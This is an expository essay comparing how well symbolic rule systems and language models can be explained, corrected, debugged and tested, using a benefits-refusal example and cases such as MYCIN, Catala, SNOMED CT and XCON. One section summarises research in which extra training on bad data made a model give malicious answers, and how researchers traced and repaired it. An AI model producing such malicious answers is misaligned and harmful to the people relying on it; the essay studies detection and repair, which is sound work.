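No published experiment seems to have compared how well people rely on a logical derivation and on a language model's written reasons for the same answers. This is surprising, because people often claim that the derivation is better for users.

The closest study is *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), which showed different groups of people DeepSeek R1's chains of thought, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or correct traces generated by an algorithm. People found R1's chains of thought took the most effort to follow. They rated the algorithm's traces the most interpretable and R1's chains of thought the least, with the summaries and later explanations in between. This favours formal traces, but the ratings are only people's opinions of what they read, and Palod's results show that such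 ratings may mean little.

Formal structure can also support a better explanation in ordinary language. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) linked written proofs to versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, so that readers could try steps on concrete examples and see which steps depended on which. An instructor preferred these readers' descriptions of the proofs to those of readers who had used a chatbot. The experiment measured understanding, and readers did not have to decide whether to accept the proofs.

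A trace-like explanation can serve users poorly when the advice is poor. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) tested planning advice in two games. When the system gave suboptimal advice, explanations that followed a chain of causal links led to the least efficient plans of any explanation tested. Explanations that named the intermediate goal worked better, perhaps because a player who knows the goal can look for another way to reach it.

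Comparing the auditors of 1995 with Theta's users would be an unsafe way to fill the gap, because the expert-system and language-model studies differ in far more than the type of explanation. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes a similar problem in two experiments, one of them on diagnosis from chest X-rays, that seemed to contradict each other about which type of explanation is better. In both, the explanations came with other information that could have affected people's decisions, so neither experiment could show that one type was inherently better.

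For now, the claim that symbolic reasoners are more transparent to end users is a hypothesis. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) reserves the top level of its transparency scale for systems of which users have an accurate mental model, and says that establishing this requires tests with end users. By that standard, a system wouldn't reach the top level just by providing a derivation trace.

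### Designs that reduce over-reliance

Explanations can do more than persuade. In Kim's experiment, links to sources raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, for instance by stating population figures that didn't support its conclusion. People clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the responses that had them, so part of the benefit may have come from just seeing the links. That is a little worrying because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes, citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly.

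*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. The first group includes cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can rely on the AI, for example by having them commit to an answer first. This can reduce over-reliance, but it takes effort. The third apartment experiment used a similar order and found no harm from showing the formula, though it wasn't designed to test whether the order was the reason.

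*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of doing a task themselves against the effort of checking the AI's explanation. If checking takes nearly as long as solving the problem, they may be tempted to accept the answer unchecked. An explanation is most likely to help when the task is hard and the explanation makes mistakes easy to find.

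Making users more sceptical of a model doesn't necessarily make them rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that matched each claim in a language model's answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 users trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on the model's text didn't change significantly, possibly because they were short of time and busy learning the tool.

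These results favour sending Ana a letter that puts the relevant clause next to the decision: "We refused your claim because you are a student. The regulation exempts students with children. Do you have a child?" She could check this in seconds, whereas working out her entitlement from the whole regulation might take days. She would also learn what would change the decision.

The first office could attach the clause to R3 once and print it with every refusal that uses the rule. The second could have its model quote the clause and use a simple program to check that the quotation appears in the regulation. Neither method guarantees that the clause is the right one. To find out whether the letter works, the office would have to test it on claimants who were rightly refused and claimants who were wrongly refused, and count how many in each group appeal.

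## Can domain experts check and correct what the system knows?

Ana needs a letter that quotes the exemption because she has never read the regulation. A benefits lawyer who has read it can spot the gap in R3 and give a programmer the missing words. The first office then applies the corrected rule to every later claim.

The best argument for symbolic reasoners is probably that the lawyer can check the knowledge itself, whereas a lawyer at the second office can only check samples of what the model does. But R3 is easier to check and correct than most rules, because it is one sentence of English, few other rules depend on it, and anyone can look up the exemption in a published text.

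### Correcting MYCIN in a dialogue

In the 1970s, Randall Davis wrote a program called TEIRESIAS that let an expert correct MYCIN without a programmer's help. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, reproduces a full session. MYCIN had concluded that the bacteria in a patient's blood might be *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, were missing. The session then went like this:

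1. TEIRESIAS displayed Rule 184, which had produced the wrong answer. The rule gives weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* if an organism has certain laboratory characteristics and MYCIN does not know its family.
2. The expert approved the rule but answered that it should not have applied, because MYCIN should have identified the family as Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have identified that family and marked the condition on which each had failed. The expert approved both and agreed that neither fitted this patient, so a rule had to be missing.
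4. The expert typed a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS misread its two conditions as four, and the expert corrected them.
5. TEIRESIAS compared the new rule with existing ones on the same topic and found that similar rules also mentioned where the organism had entered the body. It proposed a condition about this, which the expert accepted.
6. TEIRESIAS stored the rule with its author, date and reason, and ran the case again. All three errors had gone.

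One rule fixed three errors by changing which other rules applied. Once MYCIN had the organism's family, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule could use the family to conclude *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

The session is an unusually easy case because Davis had created the fault himself, by deleting a single rule, and was also the expert using the system. The reason stored with the new rule was that the system had failed to conclude the family when it could have. This describes the program's behaviour but gives no medical grounds for the rule, a gap Clancey also found elsewhere in MYCIN.

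Davis acknowledges that the program left largely unsolved the difficult problem of working out how a new rule affects all the others. Rerunning one patient's case shows only that the rule works for that patient. Suppose the benefits office also has a hardship fund for people excluded from the benefit. Correcting R3 would make Ana eligible for the benefit and remove her from the fund, and a lawyer who had read only R3 would have no reason to expect this.

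The dialogue also can't start until somebody notices a wrong answer, and nothing in R1 to R4 suggests that an exemption is missing. TEIRESIAS could list the topics on which MYCIN had few rules and invite the expert to add some. But Davis saw no easy way to tell from a knowledge base what it lacks, since four rules may cover one subject completely while a hundred may be too few for another.

### Reading the notation

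MYCIN displayed its rules in English, but many other knowledge bases use diagrams or description logics, which experts can misread. *Towards Self-explanatory Ontology Visualization with Contextual Verbalization* (Liepiņš, Bojārs and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an arrow labelled "likes" that connects people to people. The arrow means that anything that likes something is a person, so if somebody records that a dog likes its owner, the reasoner will infer that the dog is a person. Users who knew the diagrams common in software engineering thought the arrow meant that people may like people, and assumed that other kinds of thing could like and be liked too.

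An expert could therefore approve a statement in a diagram but reject the same statement in English. Liepiņš and colleagues built a tool that shows the English sentences when a user clicks the arrow. They kept the diagram because earlier studies had found that newcomers understand text better but prefer diagrams in the long run.

Experts also have to judge conclusions, which can be surprising even when each statement behind them looks reasonable. Much of the research on presenting logical proofs to people comes from a group at the Technical University of Dresden. One of its test proofs had the conclusion that amputating a finger is also amputating the whole hand.

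*In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports four studies. In the first, 16 students with a basic knowledge of logic found short proofs easier than long ones. In the third, 173 people recruited online read proofs as trees or as text, either fixed or interactive, and then answered questions such as which statement could correctly replace a given step. Participants ranked trees above text for comprehensibility, but they did no better with trees or with interactive proofs. The average score was 2.36 out of 12, so the questions may have been too hard to reveal a difference.

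These results tell us little about domain experts, because most of the 173 participants had never worked with logic and the proofs used invented words, as in "every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes". The researchers had switched to such words because participants in the first study sometimes spotted an implausible statement without looking at the proof. An expert reviewer should be able to do just that. A surgeon who saw the statements behind the amputation result might spot the false one immediately. The researchers left the question of whether a full proof helps people more than a bare justification for later work.

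*On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 10 people who often work with description logics about which kinds of proof they find easier. In each of five tasks, the participants produced two proofs of the same conclusion using Evee, a set of add-ons for a popular ontology editor. An elimination proof removes one or more terms at each step and skips the small inferences, while a detailed proof includes them. A third kind uses the rules of a reasoner called ELK.

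| Conclusion | Proofs compared | Which was easier |
|---|---|---|
| Sebaceous glands are holocrine glands | Elimination and detailed | Elimination 6, detailed 1, no difference 3 |
| The same | Elimination proofs from two programs, FAME and LETHE | FAME 5, LETHE 3, no difference 2 |
| Spicy ice cream cannot exist | ELK and elimination | ELK's steps 7, elimination's steps 2, no difference 1 |
| Analysing is a condition | ELK's usual proof and a version minimised for size | Minimised version 10 |
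| The same | Minimised ELK proof and detailed | Detailed 10 |

The detailed method did badly in the first task, but every participant preferred it in the last, where it gave a shorter proof with simpler statements. Participants disagreed about whether many simple steps are better than a few intricate ones. Some preferred a short proof for the overview it gave, and others thought people would get used to harder steps. A tool should therefore offer several kinds of proof. Everyone in the study already knew the notation, so the results don't show whether a doctor or lawyer could follow the proofs.

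The group's separate web application, Evonne, is meant to adapt proofs to the reader. The user lists familiar terms, and the program hides the proof of any statement that contains only those terms. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2022), in *Evonne*, tried this on 2,000 proofs from a large medical terminology. The method shortened 770 of them, 91 to a single statement. The researchers had not yet tested whether this helps users. It could also hinder an expert looking for errors, who may need to see the derivation of a familiar-looking statement. For example, a benefits lawyer would certainly list "student" and "excluded" as familiar, so Evonne would hide the proof that students are excluded.

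### Statutes as code

Notation causes fewer problems if experts are present while programmers write the rules. Catala, a programming language for statutes, puts each piece of code beside the legal text it implements. A general rule can have exceptions, as in the statute, and the program uses an exception if it applies and the general rule otherwise. In Catala, the regulation's article on students would stand next to R3, and the exemption for parents would be written as an exception to R3.

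Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed Catala, a programming language for law, partly in response to how French agencies work. An agency's lawyers write a specification in ordinary language, and its programmers turn that into code, often without going back to the statute. Interviews at one administration showed that programmers spent hours on the phone asking lawyers what the specification meant. With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work through the text together. The lawyer reviews the code but isn't expected to write it. The process is slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of one notoriously difficult section of US tax law.

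OCaml's *package catala*, the project's entry in a software catalogue, describes Catala as a language in which lawyers can certify code as correct. The evidence for this is thin. Merigoux and colleagues showed code for that tax section to 18 French law students who had never programmed, after reversing one comparison so that "at most" became "at least". After a short briefing, ten minutes' reading and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of those seven spotted the error.

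The researchers call this very encouraging after a two-hour course, and it is impressive for complete beginners. But five people were ready to certify code that was wrong. A specialist in US tax law with more training would probably do better, and a few test cases would quickly expose a reversed comparison. Still, the study suggests that following the code and judging whether it is correct are different skills.

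A better result came from French family benefits. Merigoux and colleagues wrote the whole calculation in Catala from 27 articles of the social security code and compared it with OpenFisca, an existing open-source program. The comparison showed that OpenFisca had left out a provision exempting single-child families in overseas territories from an income cap. Its maintainers fixed the omission when they heard about it. This is the same kind of error as R3, but it occurred in a real program whose code anyone could read.

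Even the people who write the law may not know all of it. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes how researchers investigated French housing benefits without being able to get the official source code. They rebuilt the calculation themselves and met the ministry staff who draft the rules. They found that developers had made small choices nobody had noticed, some of which simplified the law, and that nobody in the administration had an overview of that area of law. Experts can check a rule against the clause it implements, but choices like these may have no corresponding clause.

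### Expertise that nobody has written down

Some experts can't state the rules they follow. Clinicians who screen infants for cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, look for subtle signs in how a baby moves, and one described the assessment as a "gut feeling". Researchers in Norway trained a neural network on 557 videos of infants instead of trying to put that knowledge into rules. The network now estimates a baby's risk from a three-minute video.

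*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of developers trying to find out what explanations three hospital clinicians needed from a model that assesses infants from video. The clinicians couldn't say when asked directly, so the developers showed them predictions for real patients without explanations and waited for questions. For the first infant, the model's estimate of 1% matched the clinicians' view, and they shrugged. The estimate for the second infant was also 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

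The developers made their breakthrough when they watched the clinicians settle a disagreement. One clinician replayed a ten-second clip three times, pointing and making noises, until the other two agreed that they saw the same thing. None of them put it into words. The developers then made a graph of the estimated risk for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians could replay the suspicious parts. For the third infant, the clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which they dismissed as a coincidence because there were no other signs.

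The clinicians seriously disagreed with the model only about the eighth infant. The model estimated the risk at 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. One of them asked, "what did I miss?", watched the video again and did a further assessment. The infant did not do very well on it. The clinicians kept their conclusion but decided to watch the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues conclude that experts need to compare a prediction with their own judgment more than they need to know how the model works. That seems right for these clinicians, who are accountable for the decision and can look at the same video. But the study covered nine infants and measured trust and use, and it didn't establish whether the model or the clinicians were right about the eighth infant. The graph also doesn't show what the model has learned. The clinicians could see a clenched fist in the high-scoring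 seconds, but they couldn't tell whether the fist had raised the score.

### What an expert can inspect in a language model

A benefits lawyer has more to read at the second office, but none of it lists what the model has learned about benefits. The model's answers show what it did with particular files. Even if it decides fifty claims from students with children correctly, it may get the fifty-first wrong because of odd wording. A chain of thought covers only one case, and the model may not apply the principle stated there to the next one.

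A lawyer can easily check cited sources, and a wrong or outdated clause is a useful warning. But citations show only which text the model was given or found, and Ana's model had the full regulation. Named internal features come closest to the model's workings, but a feature that researchers have labelled "children" shows, at best, that the network represents the topic, not what the model has learned about the law on children.

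R3 is different because it is one statement that the engine applies in every relevant case. Adding "students with children are exempt" to the language model's instructions may well improve its answers. But the regulation already contained the exemption, so the lawyer can't assume that repeating it will work where the first statement did not, and can only find out by trying more cases.

Expertise helps people catch errors in written reasoning. In the security study by Li and colleagues, two human experts rejected a false claim that three language models had accepted. But experts who read explanations don't always become more critical. The insolvency partners and managers who read more of an expert system's explanations followed its recommendation more closely. A lawyer reviewing a model's reasons would do well to decide the case before reading them.

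### Certified proofs and understanding

Mathematicians now face conclusions that are certainly correct but that they may not understand. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reports that the proof was also in the proof-checking language Lean by the next day. Mathematicians could not have absorbed a result of that importance in so little time.

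A month earlier, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They said AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

A proof can be certified correct without experts understanding it. A checker's approval shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the problem mathematicians cared about, much as the lawyer has to compare R3 with the regulation. Understanding a proof goes beyond both checks and means being able to say which idea makes it work, where it would fail if an assumption changed, and what else the idea might prove.

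One reply to the medallists is that a proof stays available after the checker has approved it, so people can study it for as long as they like. There are signs that this works. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how long certain computations must take. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. Everything they had to check and improve was in the text, so they didn't need to know how the model had found the proof.

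This answers part of the complaint, because it gives experts something they can study, which a bare answer or a network's weights would not. But it doesn't give them the time or a reason to study it, and a correct proof may contain no idea that a person can readily use elsewhere. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers now require a video in which an author explains the work.

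## How do engineers find and fix faults in each kind of system?

If the lawyer tells an engineer that Ana's refusal is wrong, the engineer has to reproduce the fault, find its cause, change something, and confirm that the change fixed the fault without breaking anything else. Even within one system, some of these steps can be much harder than others. For example, a programmer might rewrite R3 in a minute but need a week to find out what else depended on it.

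### Reproducing the fault

At the first office, the engineer enters Ana's facts again and gets the same refusal every time, as long as the office kept her file as it was and the version of the rules it used.

Some reported problems turn out not to be faults. XCON was a rule system that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes how XCON's maintainers sorted problems into five kinds: wrong descriptions of components, wrong configuration knowledge, missing configuration knowledge, input errors, and confusion by the person reporting the problem. A specific person was responsible for each of the first four kinds. Ana's refusal would have gone to the person who handled missing configuration knowledge.

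The second office's language model picks its words partly at random, so it might refuse Ana in 70 runs out of 100. The engineer can turn the randomness off, but then has to check that the fault still appears and is the same one claimants encounter. If the office rents the model, the supplier may have replaced it since the refusal. The engineer usually reproduces a rate of failure, which complicates every later step.

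### Asking whether each conclusion is right

In the early 1980s, Ehud Shapiro worked out a systematic way to locate a faulty rule, called algorithmic debugging. It treats the derivation as a tree. The wrong answer is at the root, and below each conclusion are the facts and conclusions that the program used to derive it. The search goes like this:

1. Ask someone who knows the right answers whether a conclusion in the tree is correct.
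2. If it is correct, ignore everything below it.
3. If it is wrong, ask about the conclusions directly below it.
4. Stop at a wrong conclusion that has only correct ones below it. The rule that connects them is faulty.

The lawyer would answer three questions about Ana: whether the office should refuse her (no), whether she is excluded (no) and whether she is a student (yes). The conclusion that Ana is excluded is wrong, but the fact it was derived from is right, so the fault is in R3. The lawyer never has to read a rule, whereas Davis's TEIRESIAS showed the expert the rules and asked for approval.

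*Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines what counts as a fault. Let M be the set of statements that ought to be true. A use of a rule that derives H from B₁, …, Bₖ is faulty if every Bᵢ is in M and H is not. If the root of a finite tree is wrong, the search will always find a fault, because the tree contains at least one wrong conclusion with no wrong ones below it (*Truth versus information in logic programming*, 2013). A search that starts at the root and keeps moving down to a wrong conclusion must reach one of these, since the tree is finite.

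In a large tree, asking about a conclusion near the middle is quicker because either answer rules out about half of the tree. With 1,000 conclusions, about ten questions may be enough. In *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, Insa and Silva (2011) showed that Shapiro's way of choosing the question was not optimal, although people had thought it was for three decades. They also report mature tools for the programming languages Haskell, Prolog and Java.

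Programmers have nevertheless mostly ignored the method, at least in Prolog, the main language for logic programming. Drabent (2023), in *On Feasibility of Declarative Diagnosis*, gives two reasons, the minor one being that the algorithm fixes the order of the questions. A question may take anywhere from a second to an hour to answer, so the number of questions is a poor measure of effort. Drabent would let people explore the tree in whatever order they like.

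The more serious reason is that some questions have no right answer. Drabent's example is a procedure that inserts a number into a sorted list. Suppose the debugger asks whether inserting 2 into the unsorted list 3, 1 should give 2, 3, 1. The programmer never decided what should happen to unsorted lists and doesn't need to. Drabent thinks this makes the standard method inapplicable in many practical cases, perhaps most. The proposed remedy is two specifications, one for answers the program must give and another for answers it may give. The debugger then treats an answer as wrong only if the second specification forbids it, and as missing only if the first requires it and the program doesn't give it.

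When an answer is missing, such as when the system does not find Ana eligible, there is no derivation to inspect, so the debugger uses a different tree. This tree shows each question the engine tried to answer, with all the answers it found. Here it would show that "not excluded" failed when it should have succeeded. The engineer can trace that failure to the wrong conclusion that Ana is excluded, and from there to R3.

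Qiu and colleagues used a language model to write and debug Prolog programs for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model writes the rule as a program. If the program fails on the example grids, the model reads the derivation tree, picks out suspicious steps and revises them. With GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, the system solved 98.33% of the public evaluation tasks within two attempts. The researchers attribute their gains mainly to the derivation trees rather than to error messages or conversation.

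The example grids catch the model's mistakes in these puzzles, but a benefits office has no such check. If the model that overlooked Ana's exemption took over the lawyer's job, it might wrongly confirm that she is excluded. The search would then locate the fault in R4, the rule that the office refuses excluded people, even though that rule is correct.

### When one deletion is not enough

Once an engineer knows which rules support a false conclusion, the simplest repair is to delete a fact or rule. A justification is a minimal set of facts and rules from which the conclusion follows. Deleting one member breaks that justification, but the conclusion may still follow from another.

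Take again the rule that excludes people who apply late. Call it R5, and suppose a clerk misread a date and wrongly recorded Ana as late. Her refusal then has two justifications:

- J₁: she is a student, R3, R4.
- J₂: she applied late, R5, R4.

To remove the refusal, an engineer has to delete a *hitting set*, a set H that shares at least one member with every justification. As *Axiom Pinpointing* (2020) notes, repairs can be computed from justifications in this way. Several choices are possible here:

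| Delete | Result |
|---|---|
| R3 only | The office still refuses Ana, because of J₂ |
| R4 | No refusal, but the system can no longer refuse any excluded person, and Ana is still not eligible |
| The student fact and the late record | Ana is eligible, but her file is false and the next student with a child is refused |
| R3 and R5 | Ana is eligible, and so are childless students and people who really did apply late |
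| R3 and the late record | Ana is eligible, and so are childless students |

*Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (2021) defines an optimal repair as one that removes the fewest statements. When all justifications share a statement, deleting it is enough. By this definition, the optimal repair for Ana is to delete R4, which is probably the worst repair in the table. None of the repairs listed is quite right, because the engineer should correct the date and add the exemption to R3 rather than delete the rule. Hitting sets show where changes could remove the refusal, but the engineer still needs the regulation to choose the right change.

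Finding every justification can also take a long time, because the number of justifications can grow exponentially. If a conclusion takes ten steps and either of two rules can support each step, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 justifications. Peñaloza's *Explaining Axiom Pinpointing* describes the usual method, which finds one justification, removes one of its members, and looks for another justification in what is left. It then systematically restores and removes members until it has found them all.

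### A finger and a hand in SNOMED CT

The Dresden researchers showed their participants a proof that amputating a finger is amputating a hand. The proof came from a real fault in SNOMED CT, a very large medical terminology written in a description logic. In *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, Baader and Suntisrivaraporn looked for the cause in the January 2005 release, which had 379,704 axioms, or formal statements.

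The simple deletion algorithm, which tests one axiom at a time, had not finished after 24 hours. A version that tries to discard half of the axioms at once took 26 minutes. The researchers then used a program to select the 57 axioms that could be relevant to finger amputations, and searching only those for a justification took half a second. The search found six axioms, and a further check showed that this was the only justification. Peñaloza thinks it would have been almost impossible to find these six without an automated method.

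The cause was the way SNOMED CT described anatomy, with three terms for each body part. For the hand, these were the entire hand, the proper parts of the hand, and the "hand structure", which covers both. The definition of a hand amputation referred to the hand structure, which includes the fingers, so removing a finger counted as amputating a hand.

Baader and Suntisrivaraporn give a simplified version with twelve axioms, which shows why deleting an axiom would be a poor repair. The false conclusion depends on four axioms, two that define the amputations and two that describe the anatomy of the hand. The two anatomical axioms also support the correct conclusion that an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand, so deleting either one would remove both conclusions. It is better to rewrite the two definitions of amputation so that they refer to the entire finger and the entire hand.

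An engineer can check such a repair thoroughly. That release implied more than five million relations of the form "every A is a B". A program can compute them all before and after the change and list the differences, so a doctor only has to judge those. At the benefits office, the same comparison would show which kinds of claimant get a different decision after someone edits R3.

### Thousands of rules in XCON

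XCON is the best-known evidence that symbolic systems can be hard to repair. The project began in 1978, and the prototype that DEC tested in early 1980 had about 750 rules. According to Bobrow and colleagues, it had about 3,500 by 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work. It configured over 97% of orders for one family of computers. Maintenance was well worth the money, but it was expensive even though the rules were supposed to make the knowledge easier to manage.

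A year later, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or around 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, and DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor.

The difficulty came partly from the number of rules and the pace at which DEC's products changed, and partly from the form of the rules. One typical XCON rule applied when the program was fitting certain modules into a box and had decided which one to try. It made the program start checking the space for another component. This rule is an instruction about what to do next, so it isn't true or false the way R3 is. Shapiro's questions don't work on it, because nobody can say whether "start checking the space" is a correct conclusion without knowing what all the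 other rules will do afterwards. Bobrow and colleagues mention that fixing a problem could mean redesigning a whole set of rules because they interacted with earlier ones.

Ordinary code would not necessarily have been easier to maintain. DEC's three earlier attempts to automate the job failed at least partly because conventional programming made it hard to add knowledge and to see how the pieces interacted.

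A later system at AT&T suggests that separating knowledge from instructions helps. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues) describes PROSE, which configured telephone equipment. Its product knowledge consisted of descriptions, such as how many circuit packs fit on a given type of shelf, and the system checked them for contradictions, often before anyone ran it. Product experts could follow the descriptions with a little help and joined the code reviews. Although some of the products changed almost as fast as DEC's, the developers found that they could still respond quickly. But they were assessing their own system, and they didn't measure how long comparable repairs took in XCON.

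### Locating a fault in a network

Shapiro's method only works on a faithful record of the reasoning, so it wouldn't be safe to use on a language model's chain of thought, which may not show how the model reached its answer. A lawyer could mark the line "no exemption applies" as wrong without finding the cause of the refusal.

For years, engineers hoped that post-hoc explanations would help them find faults in learned systems. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested this by planting bugs in image classifiers and examining heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the answer. The maps could reveal that a network was relying on the background instead of the animal in the picture, but they did not reliably identify training pictures with wrong labels. Some kinds of map hardly changed even when the researchers replaced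 the weights in the network's later layers, so they could not be used to find faults there. People asked to judge whether a model was defective relied mainly on its answers and failed to identify defective models from the maps.

The test used image classifiers from 2020, and engineers would not now use these heat maps on a language model. But its method is still right, because it checks whether an explanation leads someone to a known fault.

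Data attribution looks for the cause in the training data. In principle, an engineer could remove one document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes, but that is far too expensive to repeat for every document. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The influence of document d on answer a is roughly

gₐ · H⁻¹ g_d

where g_d is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the document more probable, gₐ is the same for the answer, and H describes how sharply the training error curves around the current weights. A large positive value means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more likely.

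Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. For the larger models, the most influential training texts were often related to the answer by theme rather than by wording. But the influence nearly vanished when the researchers reversed the order of the key phrases, a weakness that would be hard to guess from reading the texts.

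For Ana's refusal, the method might find old advice pages stating that students cannot claim. These would be a useful lead, but much weaker than a justification. Deleting R3 from J₁ is certain to break that derivation, whereas deleting one advice page might change nothing, because the model could have learned the same thing from thousands of others. The estimate may also be wrong.

### A fault traced to features and data

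The other place to look is the network's internal features, which circuit tracing also uses. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) follows one fault through all four steps. Earlier researchers had found that training GPT-4o further on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect with several other kinds of bad training data.

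To find the cause, the researchers compared the model's features before and after the extra training. They examined one feature that had become more active and found that, in ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the damaged model reduced them. The extra training had apparently strengthened a character the model had already learned from its original data.

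The researchers repaired the damaged model by training it on a few hundred harmless examples, after which the malicious answers largely disappeared. An engineer could have tried this without knowing about the feature. The feature's more distinctive use was as a warning sign, since its activity helped predict which models would misbehave.

As in Davis's session with MYCIN, the researchers had caused the fault themselves. They had a version of the model without the fault to compare with, and they knew which training had caused it. The second office may have no such version and no particular training to blame, because its model may have misapplied exemptions from the start.

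### Editing weights and retraining

Engineers can also try to change a single piece of knowledge in a network. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) scrambled a model's internal representation of a subject, such as a famous building, so that the model no longer gave the right city. They then restored the activations piece by piece and found that the ones that brought the answer back were mostly in the middle layers. Finally, they edited the weights of one of these layers so that the representation of the building led to a different city.

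*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layer where tracing located a fact in a language model was a poor guide to which layer would be best to edit. A symbolic reasoner doesn't have this problem, because the programmer changes the same rule that the search identifies.

An edit to a model's weights can change too little or too much. If an engineer edits a model to say that a person has a new brother, its answers about that person's siblings and the brother's family should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that editing methods often failed to make these related changes, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. An edit can also disrupt unrelated answers that depend on the same weights, and many edits in a row can damage a model's general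 abilities.

Ana's exemption is harder to correct than a building's location because it applies to a whole class of people. The office, or its supplier, could instead train the model further on corrected decisions for students with children. The model might learn the exemption, but it might also learn that claimants with children are eligible and start to approve parents who earn 50,000. The engineer would therefore need both training examples and test cases with parents who should be refused for other reasons.

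Confirming the repair is difficult because nobody can list everything a network has learned and compare the list before and after, so the engineer has to test a sample. If the new model handles 100 randomly chosen claims without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). The measurement can also be misleading, as the count of mentioned shortcuts was in Google's accidental training run.

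### Where each kind of system is easier to repair

Faults in symbolic reasoners are easy to reproduce and, when the rules state what is true, fairly easy to locate. Engineers can easily change a rule, but choosing the right change can be hard. Systems differ most in how easily engineers can confirm that a change worked. In a terminology like SNOMED CT, a program can list every category relation that changed. In XCON, the effect of a rule depended on what thousands of other rules did next, and half of those rules changed within the year.

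Learned reasoners are easiest to change, because an engineer can add an instruction or some corrected examples without knowing what caused the fault. This helps when nobody can state the right rule, as with the clinicians who assessed infants' movements. But an engineer may also be tempted to skip the search for a cause, which leaves little indication of which other cases to check. For example, if the second office's model stops refusing Ana after an extra instruction about students with children, it may still be following the clerks' notes on everyone else's files.

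## How do testers establish that each kind of system works?

An engineer who has corrected R3, or added an instruction for the second office's model, can show that Ana now gets the benefit, but a tester has to show that the system also works for claimants nobody has looked at. The tester needs a specification of what the system should do, an oracle (a way to tell right output from wrong), and a reason to expect that results on tested cases will hold for untested ones. Readable rules help mainly with the last of these, and less than one might expect with the other two.

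### Checking rules against one another

A tester can look for some faults in written rules without running them. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe a program that did this for ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised doctors on drug treatment for cancer patients. It looked for four kinds of problem:

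- **Conflict:** two rules apply in the same situation but give incompatible results.
- **Redundancy:** two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- **Subsumption:** two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other already covers all its cases.
- **Missing rule:** a situation calls for a result, but no rule provides one.

The program collects the conditions used in all the rules that set one value, such as a drug dose. It then makes a table of every combination of those conditions and fills in the rules that apply to each. In one example, seven rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan using three yes-or-no conditions. Of the eight combinations, one had two conflicting rules, one had two redundant rules, and two had no rule.

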